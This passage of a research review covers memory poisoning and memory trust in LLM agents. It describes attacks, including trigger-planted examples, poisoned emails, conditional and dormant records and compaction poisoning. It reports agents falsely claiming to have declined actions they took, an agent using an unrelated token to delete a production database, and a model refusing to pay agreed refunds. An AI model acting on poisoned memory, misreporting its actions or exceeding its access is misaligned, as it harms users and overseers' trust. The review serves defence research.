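Here $c$ is the passage and $s_k$ is the score from request $k$. The agent stores the candidate if the average score reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five requests and a threshold of 0.7. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.8, so the agent would store that candidate.

Repeating the request mattered less than raising the threshold. On short synthetic texts, going from one request to ten increased the share of stored facts that were correct by at most two percentage points. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased it from 93.1% to 98.8% with Qwen2.5-32B. A faster version makes one request and reads the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". It takes about 25 milliseconds per fact instead of about 300, but it did worse on long conversations.

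Zhang and Li tested the gate on three sets of material in which they had made half of the candidate facts false. On the synthetic texts, the gate reduced contamination from 50% to 1.2% and rejected no correct facts. They treat this as an upper bound, since the same model had generated the test material and some of the false facts contained an outright contradiction. On two sets built from existing long conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat, contamination fell only to 34.1% and 36.7%.

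These sets are small, and the published rates imply the following counts for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Test set | Correct facts stored | False facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo with planted errors | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat with planted errors | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |

The gate rejects a fact unless the conversation supports it explicitly. Many LoCoMo facts are implied or spread over several turns, so the gate rejected 42% of the correct ones. In Multi-Session Chat, people state facts about themselves in one sentence, so nearly all the correct facts passed, but so did more than half of the false ones. Stronger models helped somewhat. With Llama-3.3-70B, contamination on LoCoMo fell to 19.0%, but the gate still rejected 32% of correct facts.

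Answers to questions about the conversations barely changed, but only because Zhang and Li had already stored a correct copy of each fact. In ordinary use there would be no such copy, so a rejected fact would be lost.

The 50% error rate also makes the gate look more useful than it would usually be. Suppose an agent extracts 1,000 facts and gets 50 of them wrong. At the LoCoMo rates, the gate would keep out 35 false facts and discard 399 correct ones. Contamination would fall from 5% to about 2.7%, but the agent would lose about eleven correct facts for each false one stopped. That loss is too high for a personal assistant. Zhang and Li recommend the gate mainly for facts that come from documents and tools, where the evidence is usually in one place.

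### From planted examples to poisoned emails

Checking a memory against its source gives no protection when the source is hostile. Early research on memory poisoning assumed an attacker with a good deal of access. *AgentPoison* (2024) placed fabricated examples of past tasks directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each example contained a string of words called a trigger. The attacker also gets the trigger into a later request, so that the agent retrieves the example and copies it.

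Some of the examples showed a harmful action. Others were harder to spot because the action was correct. In tests of a driving agent, the attack added the trigger to examples in which stopping was correct, so that the agent would associate the trigger with stopping. A reviewer who checked whether each action was sensible would have passed these examples.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* describes MINJA, an attack that requires only sending the agent queries and observing its outputs, without access to the memory store. The agent itself writes the harmful records, which later lead it through a series of bad reasoning steps when it receives a different query. The attack in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) implants records of successes that never happened, exploiting an agent's tendency to imitate what has worked before.

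Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that AgentPoison and MINJA assume the attacker has too much access. An attacker would need a user's credentials to reach the memory store or talk to the user's personal assistant, but anyone can email the user. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later writes to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, agents stored about 98% of such attacks, and about 60% went on to affect behaviour.

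### Four ways in

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, set out how outside material becomes a memory in the first place. They distinguish four write channels:

| Write channel | What starts the write | What the agent stores |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text in the input tells the agent to remember something | What the text specifies |
| Standing policy | The agent meets something that fits its general instructions on what to keep | What the model judges worth keeping |
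| Compaction | The context window fills up or the session ends | The model's summary of the session |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a task that it may need to repeat | A reusable set of steps, called a skill |

They also list nine vulnerabilities that leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source supplied which text. Two more are in developers' prompts, which give vague rules about what to store and treat trusted and untrusted text alike when asking for summaries.

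The other five lie in the surrounding software. Nothing checks a record between the decision to store it and the write itself. Text from every source shares one context window. An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying enough text, ensuring that the hostile part is present when the agent writes its summary. Nobody inspects new skills. Finally, an agent that improves its skills through use may treat a harmful step as proven because it ran without an error, and build later improvements on it.

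Dash and colleagues turned this analysis into a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks in six classes. In the first session, an agent does a task that involves the hostile material, and a model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction. In a second session, the agent gets a related request, and the researchers check whether its response reflects the stored instruction. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acted on" is a percentage of the attacks the agent stored.

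| Attack class | What the outside material contains | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | One claim repeated until a summary treats it as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
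| Fact injection | False information that looks worth keeping | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill insertion | A task that leads to a skill with a harmful step | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

An attack has to pass both stages, so its overall success rate is the product of the two percentages. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two types changed its behaviour at similar overall rates (9% and 8%). On Hermes, 71% of conditional commands and 27% of injected facts passed both stages, compared with about 0.5% of injected facts on OpenClaw.

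Both agents used the same model, so the differences come from how their developers designed the memory. Hermes has looser rules on what to store and summarises sooner. It also puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. A developer can therefore make an agent much harder to poison without changing the model, though the agent will also remember fewer useful things.

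In the test, the researchers simulated email, Slack and web browsing by pasting the material into the prompt with a label marking it as untrusted, instead of letting a tool fetch it. The label may have made the agents more cautious than they would be in real use.

Dash and colleagues also tried four defences against prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84.4% of the attacks that contained recognisable signs such as commands or heavy repetition, but 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. A false statement about company policy contains no instruction to detect, and someone would have to know the real policy to recognise that the statement is false.

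### What gets past the defences

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of defences. Its benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases at three levels of difficulty. A single-record attack puts all the harmful content in one record, such as a false address for a company's server. A fragmented attack spreads it over several records that each look harmless alone. A dormant attack stores a record that has no effect until a particular kind of request arrives, such as one for the month-end accounts.

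Each case runs once without the attack and once with it. The main measure is the behavioural corruption rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent gives the response the attacker wanted. Across ten models with no defence, this rate averaged 62.6%, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. The same models gave the right response in 91% to 97% of runs without an attack.

Stronger models were no safer. GPT-5 did best on the clean tasks and worst under attack, and Qwen3-32B (61.4%) was hardly better than Qwen3-8B (63.6%). This makes sense if the contaminated record looks legitimate, because a capable model will use it competently. Newer models might still rely less readily on their own memories.

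The table gives the corruption that remained under each defence, averaged over the models.

| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Fragmented | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
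| Input moderation | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Perplexity filter, adapted | 30.5% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 37.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 28.1% | 9.2% | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| EraseAndCheck | 27.7% | 10.8% | 30.5% | 36.1% |
| PromptGuard | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Consistency check at writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
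| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The combined defence, which uses checks when memories are written, a novelty filter and reranking at retrieval, still let about one attack in nine succeed. Clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 94% with every defence except the standard perplexity filter, which cut it to 61.3% and stopped very few attacks.

Checks made when a memory is written work well against single-record attacks, because the record contains all the evidence, but less well against attacks fragmented across several records. Ranking memories by source reliability hardly affected single-record attacks but cut fragmented ones by two thirds, probably because demoting one fragment is enough to make the attack fail.

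To find out which records were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed records from what the agent had retrieved and ran the request again. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the response when record $i$ is missing. For two records, they calculate

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

where $d(r, r_{-ij})$ is the change when both are missing. Suppose an attack requires both fragments, and a change of 1 means that it fails completely. Removing either fragment gives 1 and removing both also gives 1, so $\Omega$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two records acted independently, the effect of removing both would be the sum of the separate effects, and $\Omega$ would be 0. The average for fragmented attacks was 0.176, so the fragments did work together, though the figure is well short of the extreme case.

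For dormant attacks, a record's influence was 0.242 higher on the request that sets off the attack than on an ordinary request. Removing the poisoned records made 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses clean again, depending on the level. So the damage to a response is usually reversible if someone can identify the poisoned record. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to identify such records while the agent is running, by estimating how much each retrieved record contributes to a change in behaviour.

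With defences at the write stage, 47.2% of dormant attacks still passed every stage and changed the response, compared with 25.8% of single-record attacks. A gate just before an action can check the triggering request, which isn't available when the memory is written.

### Why one test is not enough

Ordinary safety testing can also miss dormant records. Suppose a poisoned record affects only one of the 100 kinds of request an agent handles, and a tester tries 20 kinds at random. The tester has an 80% chance of missing the affected kind and concluding that the agent works normally, which is true of the 20 kinds tested.

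In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes a study conducted with Hadis Karimipour. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of steps by an agent with memory. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Evaluations that judged each step separately could miss backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular, which became visible only in later interactions.

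A reviewer who reads every step can still miss slow drift. Suppose an agent's spending limit rises by 5% a week, each time because of another small record. No single increase looks alarming, but the limit has doubled after 15 weeks. To notice the drift, the reviewer has to compare the agent's latest behaviour with how it behaved at the start.

*Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store something false about its user. The false memory can stay dormant and then resurface in several later conversations. By then the original source may no longer be in the context, and the user sees only the assistant making an odd mistake. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) is about mistaking poisoned memory for model failure.

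It also offers a way to measure delay. The researchers repeat an attack test after $T$ further sessions and compute

$$\mathrm{SDR}(T) = \frac{1 - \mathrm{ASR}(T)}{1 - \mathrm{ASR}(0)}$$

where ASR is the share of attacks that succeed. If 20% succeed at first and 40% succeed after ten sessions, the ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the agent has kept three quarters of its original safety. They ran 14 attacks on four models, with delays of up to 20 sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) goes further, with 31 trajectories of 5 to 60 sessions, some of which mix tasks from four domains that share one memory. Researchers can also load the agent with a long history of harmless conversations first, since a poisoned record in a real store would have a lot of company.

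### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) has documented real-world attempts at memory poisoning, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company publishes a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt is meant to make the assistant remember the company favourably and recommend it later. Microsoft observed attempts against several assistants, and their success varied as the assistants' makers changed how memory works and added protections.

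This is closer to dishonest advertising than to theft, but it uses the explicit-instruction channel that Dash and colleagues describe. They also cite demonstrations by security researchers involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has given memory poisoning its own entry, ASI06, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

People do try to contaminate agents' memories, and researchers can make the more harmful attacks work. There is much less evidence about how often these attacks succeed against ordinary users. The delay makes this hard to measure, because a victim may never connect a bad recommendation in June with a link they opened in March.

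### Checks at several points

Some defences check memories at several stages. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for groups of agents that have both private and shared memories. It checks records when an agent writes or retrieves them, when they move from a private store to the shared one, and when another agent reuses them.

The first three gates use a risk score, which is a weighted sum of eight signals between 0 and 1:

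$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k$$

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suspicious origin | 0.24 |
| History of passing between agents | 0.20 |
| Claims in the record that it is valid or verified | 0.14 |
| Instructions to reuse or prioritise the record | 0.14 |
| Text that ties the record to a particular answer | 0.12 |
| Words that resemble a trigger | 0.10 |
| Several retrieved records pushing the same answer | 0.04 |
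| Distrust of the agent that wrote it | 0.02 |

The signals come from fixed text patterns and simple arithmetic, so the score requires no extra call to a language model. The write gate rejects records that match patterns for passwords and other secrets. It quarantines records that score 0.50 or more and have a doubtful origin or history, so they stay in the store but agents cannot use them. It marks some less risky records as unverified. The retrieval gate blocks records that score 0.48 or more. The threshold for sharing is stricter, at 0.34, because a shared record can reach every agent. Each gate also applies rules other than the score.

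Those further rules matter because a plainly worded false fact can have the worst possible origin and history and still score only 0.44. It would pass the thresholds for writing and retrieval, but not the one for sharing.

Xiong and colleagues tested the system with eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker. They measured how often the honest agents' final outputs used a poisoned record and failed the task. With a Qwen model, this rate fell from 51.4% to 0.3% for MINJA attacks, from 38.2% to 0.9% for MemoryGraft, and from 34.7% to 0.2% for AgentPoison. It fell less for attacks through tools on a Gemma model, from 84.4% to 56.1%. In that setting, PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector that screens retrieved records, reduced the rate to 32.3%.

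To see whether several gates are better than one, they compared the full system with a version that checks only at retrieval. They used a simplified form of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and the Gemma model:

| Version | Tasks that succeeded | Outputs that used poison and failed |
|---|---|---|
| All gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval check only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All gates, no feedback on whether answers were correct | 67.7% | 16.3% |

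The first two rows support checking at several points, but the last row shows a weakness. MAPLE-Guard raises its trust in a record after a success and lowers it after a failure, and in these tests it used the benchmark's answer key to tell successes from failures. Without the key, the full system did little better than a retrieval check that used it. A deployed agent has no answer key, and a user may not complain for weeks.

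The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the guard. An attacker who knew its text patterns could word a record to avoid them, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged metadata could defeat it.

A-MemGuard checks retrieved memories for consensus instead of relying on a list of suspicious phrases, and it keeps a separate store of lessons from past mistakes. If an agent has ten records of how it handled refunds, and nine lead to the same steps while one sends the money elsewhere, that one is suspect. Torres and colleagues object that this doesn't work for stored facts, which have no comparable lines of reasoning. An agent may hold only one record of a colleague's email address, so there is nothing to compare it with. Agreement can also mislead if the attacker has planted most of the records.

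Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which has a policy on what the agent may save, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen that checks each retrieved record for hidden instructions. They report that it makes their email attack much less successful, with little loss of usefulness to the agent.

### The cost to honest users

Most of what an agent stores comes from people who are not attacking it, so a defence's errors on ordinary conversations matter a great deal. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these errors without any attacks. The test used 255 questions and five LoCoMo conversations, cut to 150 turns each. Each defence ran three times on the same model as the agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

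| Defence | How it works | What it blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Matches each turn against eight patterns typical of injection | Nothing | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | Nothing | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each turn before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
| Reranker | A model judges each retrieved record | 169 of 7,650 judgements | 3.0% |
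| All four together | | 9 turns and 101 retrieved records | 4.5% |

The provenance check could not have made a mistake, because the conversations don't record where their content came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. Its clean result therefore doesn't show how it would perform for an agent that reads email.

The reranker dropped 2.2% of the records it judged, but each question draws on ten records, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped records and was unsure about four, which Bhowmik then decided. Only two of the 50 drops had any justification in the record's content. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question.

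Even so, accuracy did not measurably fall. It changed by +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8), so the test could have missed a loss of a point or two. Dropping a relevant record turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three of 26 cases, mostly because the agent could do without the record. An earlier version of the study had reported a loss of 4.4 points, but Bhowmik found that 2.9 of those points came from running the reranker and its answers on a different model from the baseline.

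Anomaly detection appeared to improve accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik rightly doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes what the agent extracts from later turns, so accuracy with and without detection is measured on two different memory stores. In one conversation, accuracy changed by 9 points under the provenance check even though the check had blocked nothing.

I would not rely much on the accuracy figure for an agent that does more than answer questions. If the agent orders dinner without the record of a nut allergy, the meal could be dangerous even if every other detail is right. The reranker also receives each record without the question or the conversation the record came from, so it has little basis for judging trust. Bhowmik suggests supplying both but has not tested whether this helps.

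These are simple versions of each defence, so their drawbacks cannot be compared directly with the protection that Gao and colleagues measured for more developed versions. Any false alarm rate is a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one turn in 10,000 were hostile, a detector that wrongly blocked 0.4% of turns would raise about 40 false alarms for every attack it could catch. Deleting whatever it flags would mostly destroy legitimate memories, so it makes more sense to quarantine the flagged turns and let the user restore them.

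## What agents do when they must judge their own memories

To avoid these false alarms, a developer could leave out the separate checks and let the agent's own model decide which memories to trust. The model already reads the retrieved records alongside the user's request and the results of tool calls, so a capable one might detect conflicts among them. If it did so reliably, a memory gate would add delay and cost for little benefit.

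The STALE results count against this idea, but models in that benchmark had to find an indirect hint of the change in a long history. An easier test gives the model the current answer directly.

### The meeting-room test

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, built 300 short scenarios in which a model chooses between three values. In one of them, an agent has to book a meeting room, and the right answer is Room B. The agent's memory comes in four versions:

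| Condition | What the memory contains |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Clean | Room B |
| Stale | Room A |
| Explicit conflict | Both Room A and Room B |

The scenarios form two suites. In the Safety suite, the prompt also contains an authoritative calendar entry that gives Room B, so the agent can answer correctly without any memory. The Benefit suite leaves out the calendar, so the agent must use its memory or guess.

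Hu and Ramachandran measured reliance, which is how often the model chose the outdated value. They also compared accuracy with and without the memory:

$$\Delta_{\text{mem}} = \text{acc}(\text{condition}) - \text{acc}(\text{no memory})$$

A negative value means the agent would have done better with an empty store. The tests used Qwen3 models in four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much the models relied on the outdated value.

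| Model | No calendar, old value stored | No calendar, both values stored | Calendar, plain old note | Calendar, most misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 92% | 50% | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7B | 99% | 50% | 0% | 72% |
| 4B | 100% | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Hu and Ramachandran describe the first column of results as universal over-trust, which seems too harsh. Without the calendar, the agent has no evidence that the value has changed, so a perfect reasoner with the same three choices would probably follow the memory too. Accuracy fell from about 36%, close to chance, to almost zero. The 8B model still relied on the memory 100% of the time when it was allowed to reason before answering. An agent in this position needs fresh evidence or permission to ask for it.

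The Safety suite is a fairer test of judgement. An old, plain note lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, while the other three models ignored it. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more believable in three steps, for example by giving it a later date. At the last step, the 8B model followed the note every time, so its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Larger models were therefore better at resisting the plain note but more easily misled by the believable version.

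To find out why, the researchers tested all 16 combinations of four features of the note: its date, label, source and position. Dating the note later than the calendar entry raised the 8B model's reliance on it by 56 points on average, and the 0.6B model's by 26. Removing the label that marked the text as a note added 32 points for the 8B model and 23 for the 0.6B model, and giving an official-sounding source added 14 and 13. Placing the note first made the smallest model rely on it more and the two largest rely on it less. Making the note one day newer than the entry was enough to produce the date effect, and widening the gap added little.

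The larger models read the dates correctly, which may be why false dates misled them so badly. A later date is normally a good reason to prefer a record. If a colleague writes on Tuesday that the meeting has moved, Monday's calendar entry may well be wrong. A memory gate that relied on the same false date would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the gate would need to use a date that the record's author could not set, or check the calendar again.

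The prompt already included the calendar's answer, so the agent never had to decide to open the calendar or handle a failed lookup. This makes the test easier than real work. The researchers also tested only models much smaller than the frontier models behind leading agents. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were similarly susceptible to later dates.

The problem also occurs with documents. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong statement as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models followed it more often, and the 8B model followed it about as often.

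### Which memories an agent checks

An agent can also have access to the right evidence and not look at it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model acted as a software company's marketing agent and inherited six one-line memories from earlier sessions. Each memory linked to an archived source, and the agent could open two of the six.

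One memory contained advice against repeating a discount that had brought in 31% more new accounts but reduced renewals by 12 points. On day 76, a competitor was undercutting the company's prices and fewer customers were getting started with the product. The agent chose which sources to open and stated a provisional plan. On day 79, the competitor cut its prices again, and the agent had to make a final decision without opening any more sources.

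In half of the runs, the warning about the discount was out of date. A later analysis had found that the drop in renewals came from a data error, and the company had approved discounts in response to price competition. The agent's memory still contained the old warning, but the agent would have seen the correction if it had opened the warning's source.

The six models in the main run opened that source only 20.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% if they had chosen two memories at random. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory and kept the good news about sales, they opened it 66.9% of the time. The agents seem to have treated the warning as settled and used their checks on the plan they already preferred. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to message customers inside the product and asked for the two records that supported this plan.

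When the warning was out of date, the agents' final decisions followed it in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the source of the warning, so the agent still saw two sources. Decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In ten other models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

The agents used the correction well once they had it. They erred in choosing what to check, and more capable models were not consistently better at that. Opus 5 missed the important source in every main run with an outdated warning, and Sonnet 5 missed it in 24%. In a later run Sonnet 5 missed it in 64%, and Nakayashiki could not establish why. Haiku 4.5 missed it every time in the main run, but never in the corrected version of a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

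The number of checks mattered a great deal:

| Sources the agent could open | Runs in which it opened the important one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 88.7% |

The agents gave checking the warning a low priority, though they did not refuse to do it. This may have been reasonable on day 76, before the second price cut made the discount more attractive, and Nakayashiki doesn't claim it was irrational. The experiment cannot show how often such warnings go out of date in real companies, but it does show the danger of finishing the checks before the final decision is known.

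A memory gate just before the action might not solve this problem. Suppose the agent decides to send messages inside the product instead of offering a discount, because it relies on an outdated memory that discounts are a bad idea. The gate would check the premises for sending messages, which don't include the memory about discounts. To catch the mistake, it would also have to check why the agent rejected other options. A stale warning can do harm by preventing a good action, which may leave no risky action for the gate to stop.

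### Acting first and declining afterwards

An agent that finds evidence against a memory must still stop before acting on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, though it didn't focus on memory. It used 263 pairs of tasks generated by an automated system. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question.

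The tasks run in simulated environments with working tools, so the researchers could compare what an agent did with what it told the user. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. When they should have abstained, there were four outcomes:

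| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Withheld the action or answer and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| Withheld the action, but did not tell the user that it was declining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last outcome was rare overall, occurring in 115 runs, but about half the tasks were only requests for information. On tasks that required the agent to change something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures exclude agents that recognised the problem too late and said nothing about it.

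A user who receives a false assurance may not know that anything needs fixing. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. An apology would not restore the flight, but a check before the tool call could have stopped either action.

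Some of these failures came from missing evidence, but many did not. In scenarios where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway. Contradictory evidence was the hardest, with an average of only 28% of pairs correct. For example, a file might describe itself as the approved 2024 version while the official register listed 2025. An agent faces much the same difficulty when a stored address disagrees with a new message.

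The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information. This is a good reason to have a separate check on consequential actions. Each model did each task once, and GPT-5.4 judged the final messages, so small differences between models mean little.

### Ignoring memories that are correct

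If a developer responds to all this by instructing the agent to distrust its memory, the agent could fail tasks that depend on earlier sessions. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested such tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For instance, a customer agreed on a partial refund in one session and the agent had to pay it in another. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini completed none of these tasks. With memory, it completed between 55% and 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the memory system and the kind of work.

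In the harder tasks, a value such as a refund amount changed, and the agent had to use the latest one. In 55 episodes, a system that retrieved memories by similarity gave the agent the correct value, but the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them.

Some of those 25 failures had causes other than distrust. The store often returned the old and new values together, and the agent sometimes chose the old one, took an average or asked the user. The count may also be slightly too high. Mishra and Mishra used a program to detect whether the agent had used the value. A person who reviewed 100 cases disagreed with the program in seven, all of them cases where the agent had used the value in a form the program missed.

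An agent that has a correct value stored beside an outdated one needs some way to tell them apart. If it distrusts all its memories, it avoids the risk of using the outdated value but also loses the benefit of the correct one.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed clearer distrust in a small test. With the full history in its prompt, it completed 75% of the customer-support tasks with revised facts, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. Opus 4.8 quoted the remembered refund amounts correctly but declined to pay them. It objected that the amounts came only from its own earlier messages, which had repeated the customer's claims, and asked for a supervisor to confirm them.

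The benchmark counts this caution as failure, though a shop might want it, because a fraudster could use several conversations to make an invented refund look like one that had been agreed. Mishra and Mishra accept that the caution may be right. That depends on who is allowed to approve a refund, which a model cannot determine from the accuracy of the record alone.

Outdated records also reduced task success. When the researchers added them to the customer-support memory at a rate of 30%, success fell by 25 percentage points for a system that combined stored facts with similarity search. It fell by 20 points for a system that used stored facts alone, but that drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could have been due to chance.

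### Harm in deployed agents

A limited search found no documented case of a deployed agent causing serious harm by relying on an unreliable stored memory. The closest incident involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

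Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the agent had been doing a routine task when it ran into a credential problem. It found an unrelated access token and used it to delete a storage volume, which also held the latest backups. The most recent backup the company could recover was three months old. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying".

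Neither this account nor The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* connects the deletion to a stored memory. Neither describes a log of what the agent had retrieved, which an investigator would need before blaming a memory for the error. The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause because the model produced it afterwards, in answer to a question. The incident does show that a confident guess can do serious damage when the surrounding software requires no confirmation.

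### What better models might change

Some of these weaknesses may well fade. Three of Hu and Ramachandran's four models already ignored a plain, outdated note when they had current evidence, and the two largest almost always chose correctly when memory held both the old and new values. Newer models may get better at telling old values from new ones after retrieval. However, in Mishra and Mishra's customer-support test, Claude Sonnet 5 completed only 75% of tasks with similarity search. It completed all of them with a memory system that overwrote old values, so changing how memories are stored could help without a better model.

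Models improve less reliably at knowing when to stop. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from four families. The Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Across all 17 models, success on one version of a task did not make success on the other version more likely. Developers can probably train models to show more restraint, but they can't assume that more capable models will show it.

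A simple instruction might also improve agents' choice of what to check. In a later experiment, Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that stated a limit on one of the possible actions. The agents then opened the important source in 99.7% of runs, and their decisions followed the current record in 150 of 150 runs instead of 16. Showing the date of the latest source on each memory did not measurably help.

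Conditions favoured the instruction. Only three memories in the store stated limits, and the agent could check two of them. The outdated limit also applied to the action that had become tempting. In a larger store, an agent could follow the same rule and use all its checks on limits that were still correct. According to Crane, PocketOS had also given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. A gate in the surrounding software can withhold the tool call even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

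The case for a gate is strongest when the agent has no evidence that anything has changed. Better reasoning can then only help the agent recognise that it should ask. A gate can require the agent to ask before a parcel leaves, without a more capable model.

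## Estimating how far a record can be trusted

If users had to confirm every record, they would probably start approving them without reading them, so the gate needs to estimate which records are doubtful. Most systems express this estimate as a trust score between 0 and 1. They can base the score on a record's age, its source, its agreement with other records, the results of earlier checks and the number of later records that depend on it.

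### What each signal detects

Age is a sign of staleness because an old record has had longer to become untrue. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, builds this into Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If no new evidence arrives, the probabilities drift towards equality:

$$p_t(v) = \lambda^{\Delta t}\,p_0(v) + \frac{1-\lambda^{\Delta t}}{n}$$

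Here $p_0(v)$ is the original probability of value $v$, $n$ is the number of possible values, $\Delta t$ is the time since the last update, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the belief fades. With two possible addresses and a $\lambda$ of 0.99 per day, a 90% belief falls to about 72% after sixty days. Each fact has its own $\lambda$, so belief in a nut allergy can fade far more slowly than belief in a hotel booking. Someone has to choose these rates, though. Singh's tests never triggered the decay, so we can't tell from them whether it helps. A score that falls with age can also favour an attacker, whose false record may be the newest in the store.

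A memory's source indicates who could have known a fact and who might have had a reason to lie about it. But it reflects only the situation when the memory was written. Nakayashiki points out that the link from a memory to its source stays correct after a newer document has replaced that source. In the marketing test, the warning against discounts came from an analysis on day 31, and that was still true after the correction on day 68. A gate would therefore have to check both whether the memory came from its source and whether that source is still current.

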